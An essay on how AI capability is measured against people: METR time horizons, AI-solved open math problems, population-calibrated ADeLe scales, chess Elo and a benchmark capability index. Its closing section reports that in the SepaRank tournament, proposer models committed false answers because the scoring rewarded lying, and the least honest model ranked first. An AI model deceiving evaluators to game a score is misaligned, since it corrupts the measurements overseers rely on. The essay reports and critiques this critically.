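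Doublings that look equal on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They replaced ln t in the formula with a flexible curve, which let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

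### Whose hours

METR's time horizon combines criterion-referenced and norm-referenced scoring. A system's success on a task is judged against a criterion, but the number of hours attached to the task depends on which people METR timed.

The choice of comparison group can make a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes contractors 27 hours would take the staff about 1.5 to 5.4 hours. The AI would have solved the same tasks in either case. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam also shifted with the comparison group.

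METR says the hours in its time horizons are best understood as those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own research tasks with time horizons that others had estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies presumably count their own researchers' hours rather than a newcomer's, which would account for a factor of 5 to 18. The rest may well be because real research is messier than benchmark tasks, as Naam argues.

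No horizon length marks the point where an AI becomes superhuman, because the formula never compares the AI's success rate with people's. Step 2 leaves out human failures, which were common. On the longer tasks in the original set, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length might therefore be about as reliable as the professionals whose times determined that length. Showing that it is better than them requires a direct comparison. Kinniment and colleagues made one on coding and optimisation tasks, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

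The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier suggested a more norm-referenced version, in which a "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month to work on the same task. This definition implies a rank among people, but testing it would take many people and many months.

### When human timings become scarce

Long tasks matter most for measuring the best systems, and they are the hardest to time. METR's researchers had to estimate the human time for 21 of the 169 tasks (12%) in the original analysis. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger set METR used until May 2026 had no valid human timing.

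Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that human completion times are more often guessed for long tasks. Cotra puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks in the November report extend the range, but they still need human completion times.

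Timing specialists on long tasks is expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing 50 tasks of 32 hours twice each would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, the same number of tasks and timings would take 16,700 hours and cost more than $5 million if each task took a working month (167 hours). If the time horizons of the best public models keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach one working month around September 2027.

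Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because including the hours of people who gave up makes a task look longer. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

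An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the times are correct for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 16-hour ones. A model that seems to have gone from 1 hour to 16 (four doublings) has really gone from 1 hour to 8 (three doublings), so the true doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias of this kind that the public data can't rule out.

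*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting how long tasks take people from how AI models perform on them, which would save the cost of new timings. This could work well for tasks similar to those people have already done. But the prediction assumes the same link between AI difficulty and human time that a time horizon does, so the predicted times can't show whether that link still holds for longer tasks.

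If nobody has completed a task, there are no human completion times to average. METR estimates the time instead, which is reasonable if someone could have finished with a few more days. But if no person could ever do the task, any estimate would be wrong. The time horizon measure therefore has a ceiling too. An AI that completed more than half the tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and so would a much better AI that could also do tasks no person can.

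### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics provide a criterion that doesn't need human timings, because no person has yet solved them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the rate was at least 70 times as high. AI systems solved some of the recent problems, and people with heavy AI assistance solved others. For instance, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's internal models.

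Problems ranked by mentions are a better domain than a developer's list of successes, because the 68 unsolved problems still count. But the claim they support is partly about people working with AI. A separate test would be needed to show how many of the 32 solved problems an AI could have solved without human help.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, lets examiners mark work that is beyond their own ability. An author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. No one needs to understand the proof, but people do need to check that the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper in which an OpenAI model proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in October.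 The Lean statement that people need to check is nine lines long.

That paper was one of 722 that OpenAI released together. The papers covered 372 open problems, about 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The same release also makes it possible to calculate a success rate, which a list of famous theorems doesn't. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. A criterion-referenced summary would be that the model fully solved about 6% of these open problems, using roughly three hours of ordinary computing for each result. (The 199-page proof was an exception and probably took far more.)

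These proofs go beyond what people had achieved, but they don't show that the system can do more than people could with equal effort, because nobody knows how much effort people had put in. Many mathematicians have probably tried the hundred most-discussed problems. For a typical problem among the 4,000, a handful of people may have tried for a few weeks.

Some of the model's solutions used ideas that mathematicians already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises a favourite technique from two recent papers, one of them Sauer's own, in the solutions to two very different problems. Someone who knew the technique and both fields might have found those solutions, but apparently nobody had tried the technique on these problems.

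The answer also depends on how one measures effort. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. At $50 an hour, that would pay a mathematician for one week to two months. Few mathematicians could expect to solve a randomly chosen problem from the list in that time, so the model is very likely ahead of the typical expert on an equal budget.

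If equal effort means years of attention from the best specialists, no such comparison between people and the system exists. Nobody can make one now for the solved problems, because the specialists can read the answers.

The proofs also aren't evidence about ordinary tasks. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post about the October results, the computer scientist Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of them but expects some to follow once people understand the new ideas. METR's November report included some tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These were public models, not the one behind the October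 proofs, but nobody could have predicted their results on these tasks from a list of solved problems.

### Choosing the domain

Whoever chooses the domain strongly influences the result. A developer who sees the results first can define the domain to fit the successes. For example, the same run can be reported as "solved 234 open problems" or "failed to fully solve 94% of the problems it tried".

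Even when made in good faith, the choice of tests can be skewed, because researchers prefer domains where a computer can mark the answers. These domains are also the easiest to train on, since developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Tests with clear criteria are therefore likely to overstate what AI can do in general.

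Even a well-chosen domain covers very little of what a system might be asked to do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon in one domain may have a five-minute horizon in another.

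Criteria also provide no way to compare one domain with another. If a system solves 6% of a set of open problems and finds every rent clause in 95% of leases, it isn't clear which task it is better at, because the percentages depend on how hard the problems and leases are. Lewis (2026) similarly argues in *General capability* that scores within a single domain usually put models in the right order but don't show how much better one is than another. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from 0% to 1% may matter far more than going from 50% to 90%.

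The time a task takes people does not always match how hard it is for AI. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calls human time a common currency for very different tasks, but also notes that some tasks take people moments and still defeat AI, while others would take people extremely long and AI does them quickly. For example, squaring a 20-digit number, keeping the last 20 digits, and repeating this a thousand times would take a person nearly 60 hours at one single-digit multiplication per second. Giving different rounds to different people would not speed this up, because each round depends on the one before. A computer from the 1950s could do it easily, so in this domain it had a longer time horizon than the best models in METR's November report have in software.

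Percentiles allow comparisons between domains, since the 99th percentile means that one person in a hundred scores that high, in both law and chess. Dropping the human comparison would remove this common unit, which may be why some researchers are trying to put many domains on one scale by estimating how the world's whole population would do.

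## Scales calibrated to the world population

Romero and colleagues want one scale that supports both readings of a score. They start with criterion-referenced descriptions of what each level of an ability demands, then space the levels according to how many of the world's people could meet those demands. If this worked, a reader could tell from "level 3 in logical reasoning" what kind of problem a system can solve and how rare that ability is among people. Level 3 would be equally rare for every other ability.

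### The ADeLe rubrics

The descriptions come from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of rubrics and test questions that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It rates every question on 18 dimensions:

- 11 cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds
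- five kinds of knowledge, from natural science to everyday facts
- volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs
- atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or online

Each dimension has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three sample questions per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Putting ten easy sums into one question raises its level for volume but not for quantitative reasoning.

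GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated 50 questions per dimension. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on one dimension using only the questions that demand at least as much on that dimension as on any other. They fit a curve to the system's success rate at each level of demand, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. The calculation uses no results from people or other models.

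The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. A predictor based on the ratings was given pairs of questions from a benchmark left out of training, where a model had answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly. It identified the correctly answered question about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a language model trained on the text of the questions and 50% for guessing. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate.

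The rubrics evidently capture some of what makes questions hard for AI. This doesn't show that people and AI find the same questions hard, because the predictor learns separately for each model how much each demand matters.

### From a share of people to a level

Zhou and colleagues chose the spacing by thinking about education. The five levels of knowledge correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and a graduate degree, and they judged that about a tenth as many people could answer the questions at each step up. Romero and colleagues turn this into a formula:

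level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly, and the base B is the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. A question that 1 person in 1,000 can solve is at level 3 if the base is 10, and at level ln(1,000) / ln(5.1) ≈ 4.2 if the base is 5.1.

The same paper also uses a second version, log_B(√B / p), which puts every question half a level higher, at 3.5 and 4.7 in this example. The extra half level probably comes from one of ADeLe's definitions, where a question's level is the highest l at which at least 95% of random samples of 10ˡ people would include someone who solves it. By the sampling formula from the section on percentiles, p must then be at least about 3 / 10ˡ, and 3 is close to √10 (3.16). ADeLe also has a rule of thumb that 1 person in 10ˡ⁻¹ solves a question at level l, which would put the same question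 at level 4.

A constant shift doesn't matter when comparing two systems on one dimension. But both papers call the levels a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice level 3, and ratios depend on where zero is. Adding half a level to each changes the ratio from 2 to 6.5 / 3.5, or about 1.9.

### Estimating how everyone would do

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p with language models. They begin with text-only questions from five sources:

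| Source | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | more than 400,000 pupils aged 15, in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | pupils aged about 9 to 14 | 300, spread over 30 countries |
| ICAR, a free reasoning test | about 240,000 people, average age about 25 | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,000 British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

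The calibration then takes three steps:

1. A language model rates each question on ADeLe's 18 dimensions.
2. Another prompt gives a language model the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. The model estimates the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.
3. For each dimension, the researchers keep the questions on which it is the highest demand, or tied for highest. They convert the estimated success rates into levels with base 10 and fit a straight line through the average at each rubric level. If the line has slope m, the calibrated base is 10ᵐ.

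One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast he walks. Of the pupils tested, 19% got it right. If a language model estimated that 8% of the world population would get it right, the question would be at level 1.1 on the base-10 scale.

Romero and colleagues used five language models and reworded each prompt 27 ways. Supplying the observed success rate probably helps a lot, because language models are poor at judging difficulty from the question alone. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 predicted the difficulty of reading and writing questions less accurately than a smaller language model trained for the task, and that more capable models tended to treat most questions as easy. If so, better models won't automatically estimate what people can do more accurately.

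### How well the estimates hold up

To test the adjustment, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. The researchers could compare these estimates with the actual rates.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, five language models | 0.030 to 0.043 | 0.121 to 0.164 |
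| Average error with no adjustment | 0.068 | 0.129 |
| Correlation with the real rates, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the adjustment removed about half of the error. On TIMSS, three of the five models did worse than assuming everyone would score the same as the subgroup, and all five had lower correlations than that assumption. The comparison is inexact because the unadjusted figures average 87 sets of country results, while the models' figures come from a sample covering 30 countries. Still, it gives no reason to prefer the adjusted TIMSS rates.

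Romero and colleagues attribute much of the problem to culture. The correlation was about 0.59 in one cluster of countries, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and 0.02 in another, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. They argue that the method fails predictably rather than randomly. The five countries named in the first cluster have only about 5% of the world's people.

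Even the ICAR test is much easier than estimating a worldwide rate, because each subgroup is part of the whole that the model has to predict. For example, women made up 66% of one large ICAR sample, so their success rate largely determines the overall rate. The world also includes people unlike anyone in these samples, such as babies and adults who never went to school. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone makes "human level" easier for AI to reach.

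No one can check the worldwide estimates directly, and they vary between language models. On PISA, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' real success rates by 13 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's by 33.

Errors of this size matter less in the middle of the scale than at the top. If the true rate is 50% and the estimate is 47%, the level is off by 0.03 on a base-10 scale. If the true rate is 0.1% and the estimate is 3.1%, the error is still three percentage points, but the level is off by 1.5. An average error of three percentage points on ordinary reasoning questions is therefore no evidence that the method can place very hard questions on the scale.

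### Bases from 32 to about 1

If the original spacing were right, every dimension would have a base of 10. The fitted bases are very different:

| Dimension or group | Base | Level if 1 person in 1,000 succeeds | Level if 1 in 8 billion succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 4.2 | 14 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 15 | 49 |
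| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 30 | 99 |

(The last two columns apply the first formula to the fitted bases, before rounding.)

Romero and colleagues conclude that ADeLe's high levels for volume are harder than intended and those for comprehension are easier. They suggest moving some levels and writing harder questions. They consider the knowledge levels well calibrated. But going up five levels makes people who can answer a question 100,000 times as rare with base 10, and only about 3,400 times as rare with base 5.1. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge corresponds to questions that about 1 person in 20,000 can answer with base 10, and about 1 in 1,100 with base 5.1.

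The low bases may also reflect the tests. A school exam contains few questions that almost every pupil gets wrong, so correct answers to its level-4 questions can't be a thousand times as rare as correct answers to its level-1 questions, even if the rubric defines the levels that way. The fit also gives the averages for high levels as much weight as those for low levels, although the high-level averages come from few questions. For understanding other people's minds, where hard questions were especially scarce, the slope was negative, which would mean that harder questions were easier.

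Another problem is that the base describes only the slope of the fitted line, and converting a level into a share of people also requires the line's starting point. For spatial reasoning, the base alone implies that about 1 in 3 people could solve a level-5 question. The line also starts high, so the full equation implies about 1 in 90, if the fit used the version of the formula with the extra half level.

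Language models also supply both the rubric levels and the worldwide success rates in this comparison. If they wrongly treat some feature as making a question hard for people, they may give the question a high level and a low success rate, and the line would then fit well without being accurate.

### Above the best human

Romero and colleagues hope that the scale will make "above-human level" a precise statement. But the level depends on the share of people who succeed, and the smallest share above zero is one person in the world, which is level 9.9 in base 10. For a problem that nobody can solve, that share is zero and the formula gives infinity, however hard the problem is. Zhou and colleagues plan a second rubric for levels 5 to 10+, which could describe harder tasks, but in base 10, level 10 would correspond to fewer than one person in the world.

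Estimates become unreliable well before that. Zhou and colleagues say that their set has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and some models in the 2025 paper already had abilities above 5. Suppose a system gets 80% of level-4 questions and 70% of level-5 questions right. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 6.6. If the level-4 score were 75% instead, the curve would cross at 8.4. With base 10, that changes the matching share of people from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 240 million. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point, zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight. This keeps the ability estimates finite, but it makes the highest ones depend partly on an assumption. Today's models are much more capable than those in the paper, so many of their abilities would probably fall in this range.

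A level also doesn't translate directly into a rank. A test could have 1,000 questions, each of which only 1 person in 1,000 can answer. If the same people can answer all of them, an AI that gets half right is worse than those people. If each question belongs to a different speciality and each person can answer only one, an AI that gets half right beats every human by 499 questions. The AI is at level 3 in both cases. Knowledge is closer to the second case, and it is where Romero and colleagues find current AI strongest relative to people, so a modest level there could already be superhuman in the sense of "better than the best individual".

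Romero and colleagues deny that a scale calibrated on people is circular. They compare it with the foot, a unit based on the human body that can measure other objects. James Watt's horsepower put very different machines on a common scale, and it now applies to engines far stronger than any horse. By the same reasoning, researchers could use human data to fix the scale's levels once, then place any person, group or AI system on it.

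This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but horsepower, unlike the levels, has a physical definition. Watt set it at 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, so an engineer can check a 200-horsepower engine by measuring how fast it lifts a known load, without comparing it to horses. For most of ADeLe's dimensions, nobody has an equivalent measurement that extends beyond the best people's abilities. Volume is a partial exception because it depends on working time, and a task can take longer than any one person has.

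Researchers who agree on fixed levels can compare AI systems even if the estimates behind the spacing are wrong. Similarly, the first official metre was about 0.2 millimetres shorter than the fraction of the Earth's circumference it was meant to be, but this did no harm because everyone used the same metre. If the estimates are wrong, though, researchers can't use the scale to claim that 1 person in 1,000 would do as well as a given system.

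## Ratings and tests that need no human at the top

A scale based on the share of people who succeed can't measure ability beyond that of the best person. Chess ratings can, because they depend on who beats whom rather than on how rare a player's skill is. AI researchers have applied this idea to language models by treating benchmarks as opponents or by having models write questions for one another. Other researchers define a problem's difficulty by how much computation it takes to find the answer.

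### The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. (This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question, and one logit is about 174 points.)

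Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, had 2840 points in March 2026, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), a Chess.com article. Against a chess program, or "engine", rated 3700, Carlsen's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(860 / 400)) = 1 / 142 ≈ 0.7%

That is seven points in a thousand games, for example from 14 draws and 986 losses.

The 3700 is a round figure, and ratings differ between lists. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, gave Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3792 in fast "blitz" games, based on nearly two million games among 2,782 programs. De Billoëz (2026), in the computer-chess forum thread *Real engine ELO*, reported a rating of about 3600 for Stockfish in slower "rapid" games. Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would be 0.4% with the first rating and 1.2% with the second.

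De Billoëz concluded that at least one of the lists must be wrong. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, replied that both can be accurate because they rate two unconnected pools of players. Each list's ratings predict results within its own pool, so a 3600 on one list can't be compared with a 3600 on the other.

### Few games link engines to people

The same problem affects any comparison of an engine's rating with Carlsen's. The zero point of an engine rating list is a convention, as in the Rasch model, so only games against people can show where the engines belong on the human scale.

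Games against the strongest engines are too one-sided to measure how far those engines exceed human players. If Carlsen played Stockfish 100 times and lost every game, the best estimate of the rating gap would be infinite, like the ability estimate for a perfect test score. The match would support only a lower limit of about 730 points, assuming that any points Carlsen might score would come from draws. Games in which the engine starts without a pawn or a knight would be closer, but someone would have to convert that handicap into rating points.

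Testers can instead build a chain in which people play weak engines, weak engines play stronger ones, and so on up to Stockfish. This is ordinary linking through shared opponents, but an error at the bottom shifts every rating above it, and that error may be large. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, another forum thread, one poster estimates that two engine lists differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines about as strong as good amateurs, and has very little human data for choosing between them.

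When people could still compete with chess engines, the Swedish Chess Computer Association adjusted its list of engine ratings to match results against human players. It lowered the whole list repeatedly, and the reductions Kominek quotes total about 280 points between 1985 and 2000.

An engine scale can also be stretched, so that 100 points mean less than they do among people. Computer Chess Index (2026) used bots to compare its engine ratings with those on Lichess, a popular chess site, and got a rough conversion:

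Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

A gap of 100 points on the index is therefore about 55 points on Lichess. If the CCRL scale were stretched by the same factor above Carlsen's level, the 860-point gap would shrink to about 470 points on the human scale, and Carlsen's expected score would rise to 6%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the index and CCRL are different lists and Lichess has its own pool of players.

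Kominek once produced a much worse distortion by accident. In an experiment on New Year's Day 2023, several versions of Stockfish played one another while examining up to about 260,000 positions per move. Above that limit, each version played only against itself, with one side allowed to examine more positions than the other. Versions 10 and 11 reached ratings above 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. But Kominek is sure that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both had the same limit. The older versions got higher ratings because they were better at beating weaker copies of themselves.

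Chess engines are clearly better than people even without an exact link between engine and human ratings, though the size of their lead is much less certain. Even if the engine lists were 280 points too high, Carlsen would score only about 3% against an engine listed at 3700.

### Who wins, and by how much

A rating gap also depends on what counts as a win, so it doesn't measure how much better one side plays. If a player wins 60% of games against an opponent, with no draws, the gap is 70 points. If the two instead play matches of 101 games and only the winner of the match counts, the same player wins about 98% of the matches and the gap is about 680 points, even though both play exactly as before.

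Draws have the opposite effect. If a weaker player can always draw half its games, the stronger one can't score more than 75%, so the rating gap can't exceed 191 points. Kominek found that Stockfish versions from 12 onwards could always secure a draw in some of the test openings, which helps to explain why their ratings levelled off. A perfect chess player might be rated only modestly above today's best engines, because the rules limit how much more it could score.

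### Benchmarks as common opponents

Two language models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, provided that other models connect them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their method is behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale published by the research group Epoch AI. It works like this:

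1. Collect published benchmark scores, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, which is about a fifth of all possible pairings.
2. Assume that a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D, scores 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). The slope α is low for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions.
3. Find the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best.
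4. Choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

For example, two benchmarks might both have a slope of 4. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and a newer model scores 88%, so the newer model must be 0.5 units ahead. The newer model scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is 0.5 units above it. A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark and one unit above the old model. The method predicts that the third model would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

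Ho and colleagues' method requires no human scores, but it does require answer keys and benchmarks hard enough that the best models don't get everything right. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate its difficulty.

The best model in their data, GPT-5, has a capability of 2.65, and GPT-4 has 1.60. (Many stronger models have come out since, and the public index uses rescaled numbers.) Ho and colleagues admit that a capability of 3 has no clear meaning. They suggest comparing a gap with one that people know, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or converting capability into METR's time horizon:

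time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, while METR measured two and a quarter. The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85, but it depends on human working times, which the index itself does not use.

A single number summarizes an AI model's benchmark performance fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explains 71% of the variation on average. It still misses some consistent differences, such as Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark in half would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same.

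### Placing people on the index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to relate AI capability scores to human expertise. It uses human scores from published studies to add groups of people to the data as if they were AI models. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on its version of the scale.

| Group | Estimate | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
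| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH level 5 90% |

The groups fall in the expected order, but the evidence for their positions is very thin. The 89.8% on MMLU is an educated guess by the benchmark's creators. The 79.6% for committees on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with one another, not a test score. The 40% on MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, comes from one doctoral student in computer science. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% that random guessing would give, and the formula in step 2 doesn't adjust for guessing.

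The estimate of 4.53 for top performers depends on two people, a leading player of the photograph game and a three-time olympiad gold medallist who took MATH. Earlier AI models had already scored above the medallist's 90% on MATH, so that result can't be what puts the group so far above GPT-5, and the estimate must come mostly from the photograph game. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab forecasts that AI will reach the level of top performers around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval excludes uncertainty about where top performers are on the scale, which is probably the largest source of error.

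The mapping also works only when some benchmarks are left out. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight of the 38, most of them common-sense tests that are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models. With those included, the average human came out above the domain expert, because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, on which they did well, while the experts had taken graduate-level science tests. When the researchers filled in the experts' missing scores by assuming full marks on the common-sense tests, most expert groups moved back above average people.

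That repair suggests that much of the problem is missing data, and giving the same people both easy and hard tests would help. But more data can't fix a difference in what people and machines find hard. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the "linear model", which places all intelligent beings on a single line. Even if the index ranks AI models well, it is poor evidence of where a person ranks among them, because a person's position depends heavily on which tests they took.

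One reader objected that AI can't have fully surpassed average people and experts, since employers still hire both. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that its claims cover only closed-ended technical and scientific tests. With that limit, "domain expert level" means little more than scoring about as well as experts did on GPQA.

### Models that set each other questions

The index still needs people to write benchmarks. If models write the questions instead, the test can get harder as they improve, but it is hard to find someone to mark the answers.

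One solution is to have a computer check the answers. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six language models wrote short programs and predicted what one another's programs would print. Running a program gives the right answer, so a model doesn't need to be able to answer its own questions. Questions from weaker models reliably distinguished between stronger ones. The models could also write questions that favoured themselves, so a ranking may depend on which models write the questions.

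SepaRank, which Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues introduced in July 2026, tries to do without any judge at all:

1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer.
2. Several other models, the solvers, each state a probability that the committed answer is yes.
3. The proposer earns the variance of those probabilities, so it does best when the solvers disagree.
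4. Each solver loses (p − y)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the committed answer was yes and 0 if it was no.
5. At the end of each round, the scores for proposing and for solving are standardised across all the models and averaged. The models are ranked by their totals.

Suppose five solvers give 90%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. The variance is 0.126, about half of the maximum possible with five solvers. If the committed answer was yes, the first solver loses 0.01 and the last loses 0.81. A solver that always gives 50% loses 0.25 every time.

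The rule for proposers is clever because it gives them no reward for unfair questions. If a proposer poses the question "Is the number I'm thinking of even?", every sensible solver answers 50%, so the variance is zero and the proposer earns nothing. The same should happen with cryptographic tricks, such as multiplying two huge primes and asking whether the smaller one ends in 3. Multiplying them is easy, but solvers who can't factor the product should all give the same low probability.

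Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question and the models' reasoning set to a minimum. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks, though with only 11 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.99. The models also ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and most reasonable tests would put those two in the right order. The correlation is weaker evidence that SepaRank can order models of similar ability, as a test for the best systems would have to. A proposer can score well by writing questions that separate weak models from strong ones. Han and colleagues suggest choosing successful models as solvers more often, so that proposers have to find questions that separate the best models from each other.

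A more serious problem is that the scoring rewards lying. In one version of the game, proposers wrote short programs and committed to what each program would return. They committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much. If a program obviously returns yes and the solvers trust the proposer, they all assign yes a probability of about 98%, and the proposer earns almost nothing. If the proposer is known to lie, three solvers might still assign 98% while two assign 30%, which raises the variance to 0.11. GPT-5.5 ranked first and was the least honest proposer. Claude Opus 4.8, which committed to the true output 97.5% of the time and usually put helpful comments in its programs, did worse than its benchmark scores would suggest.

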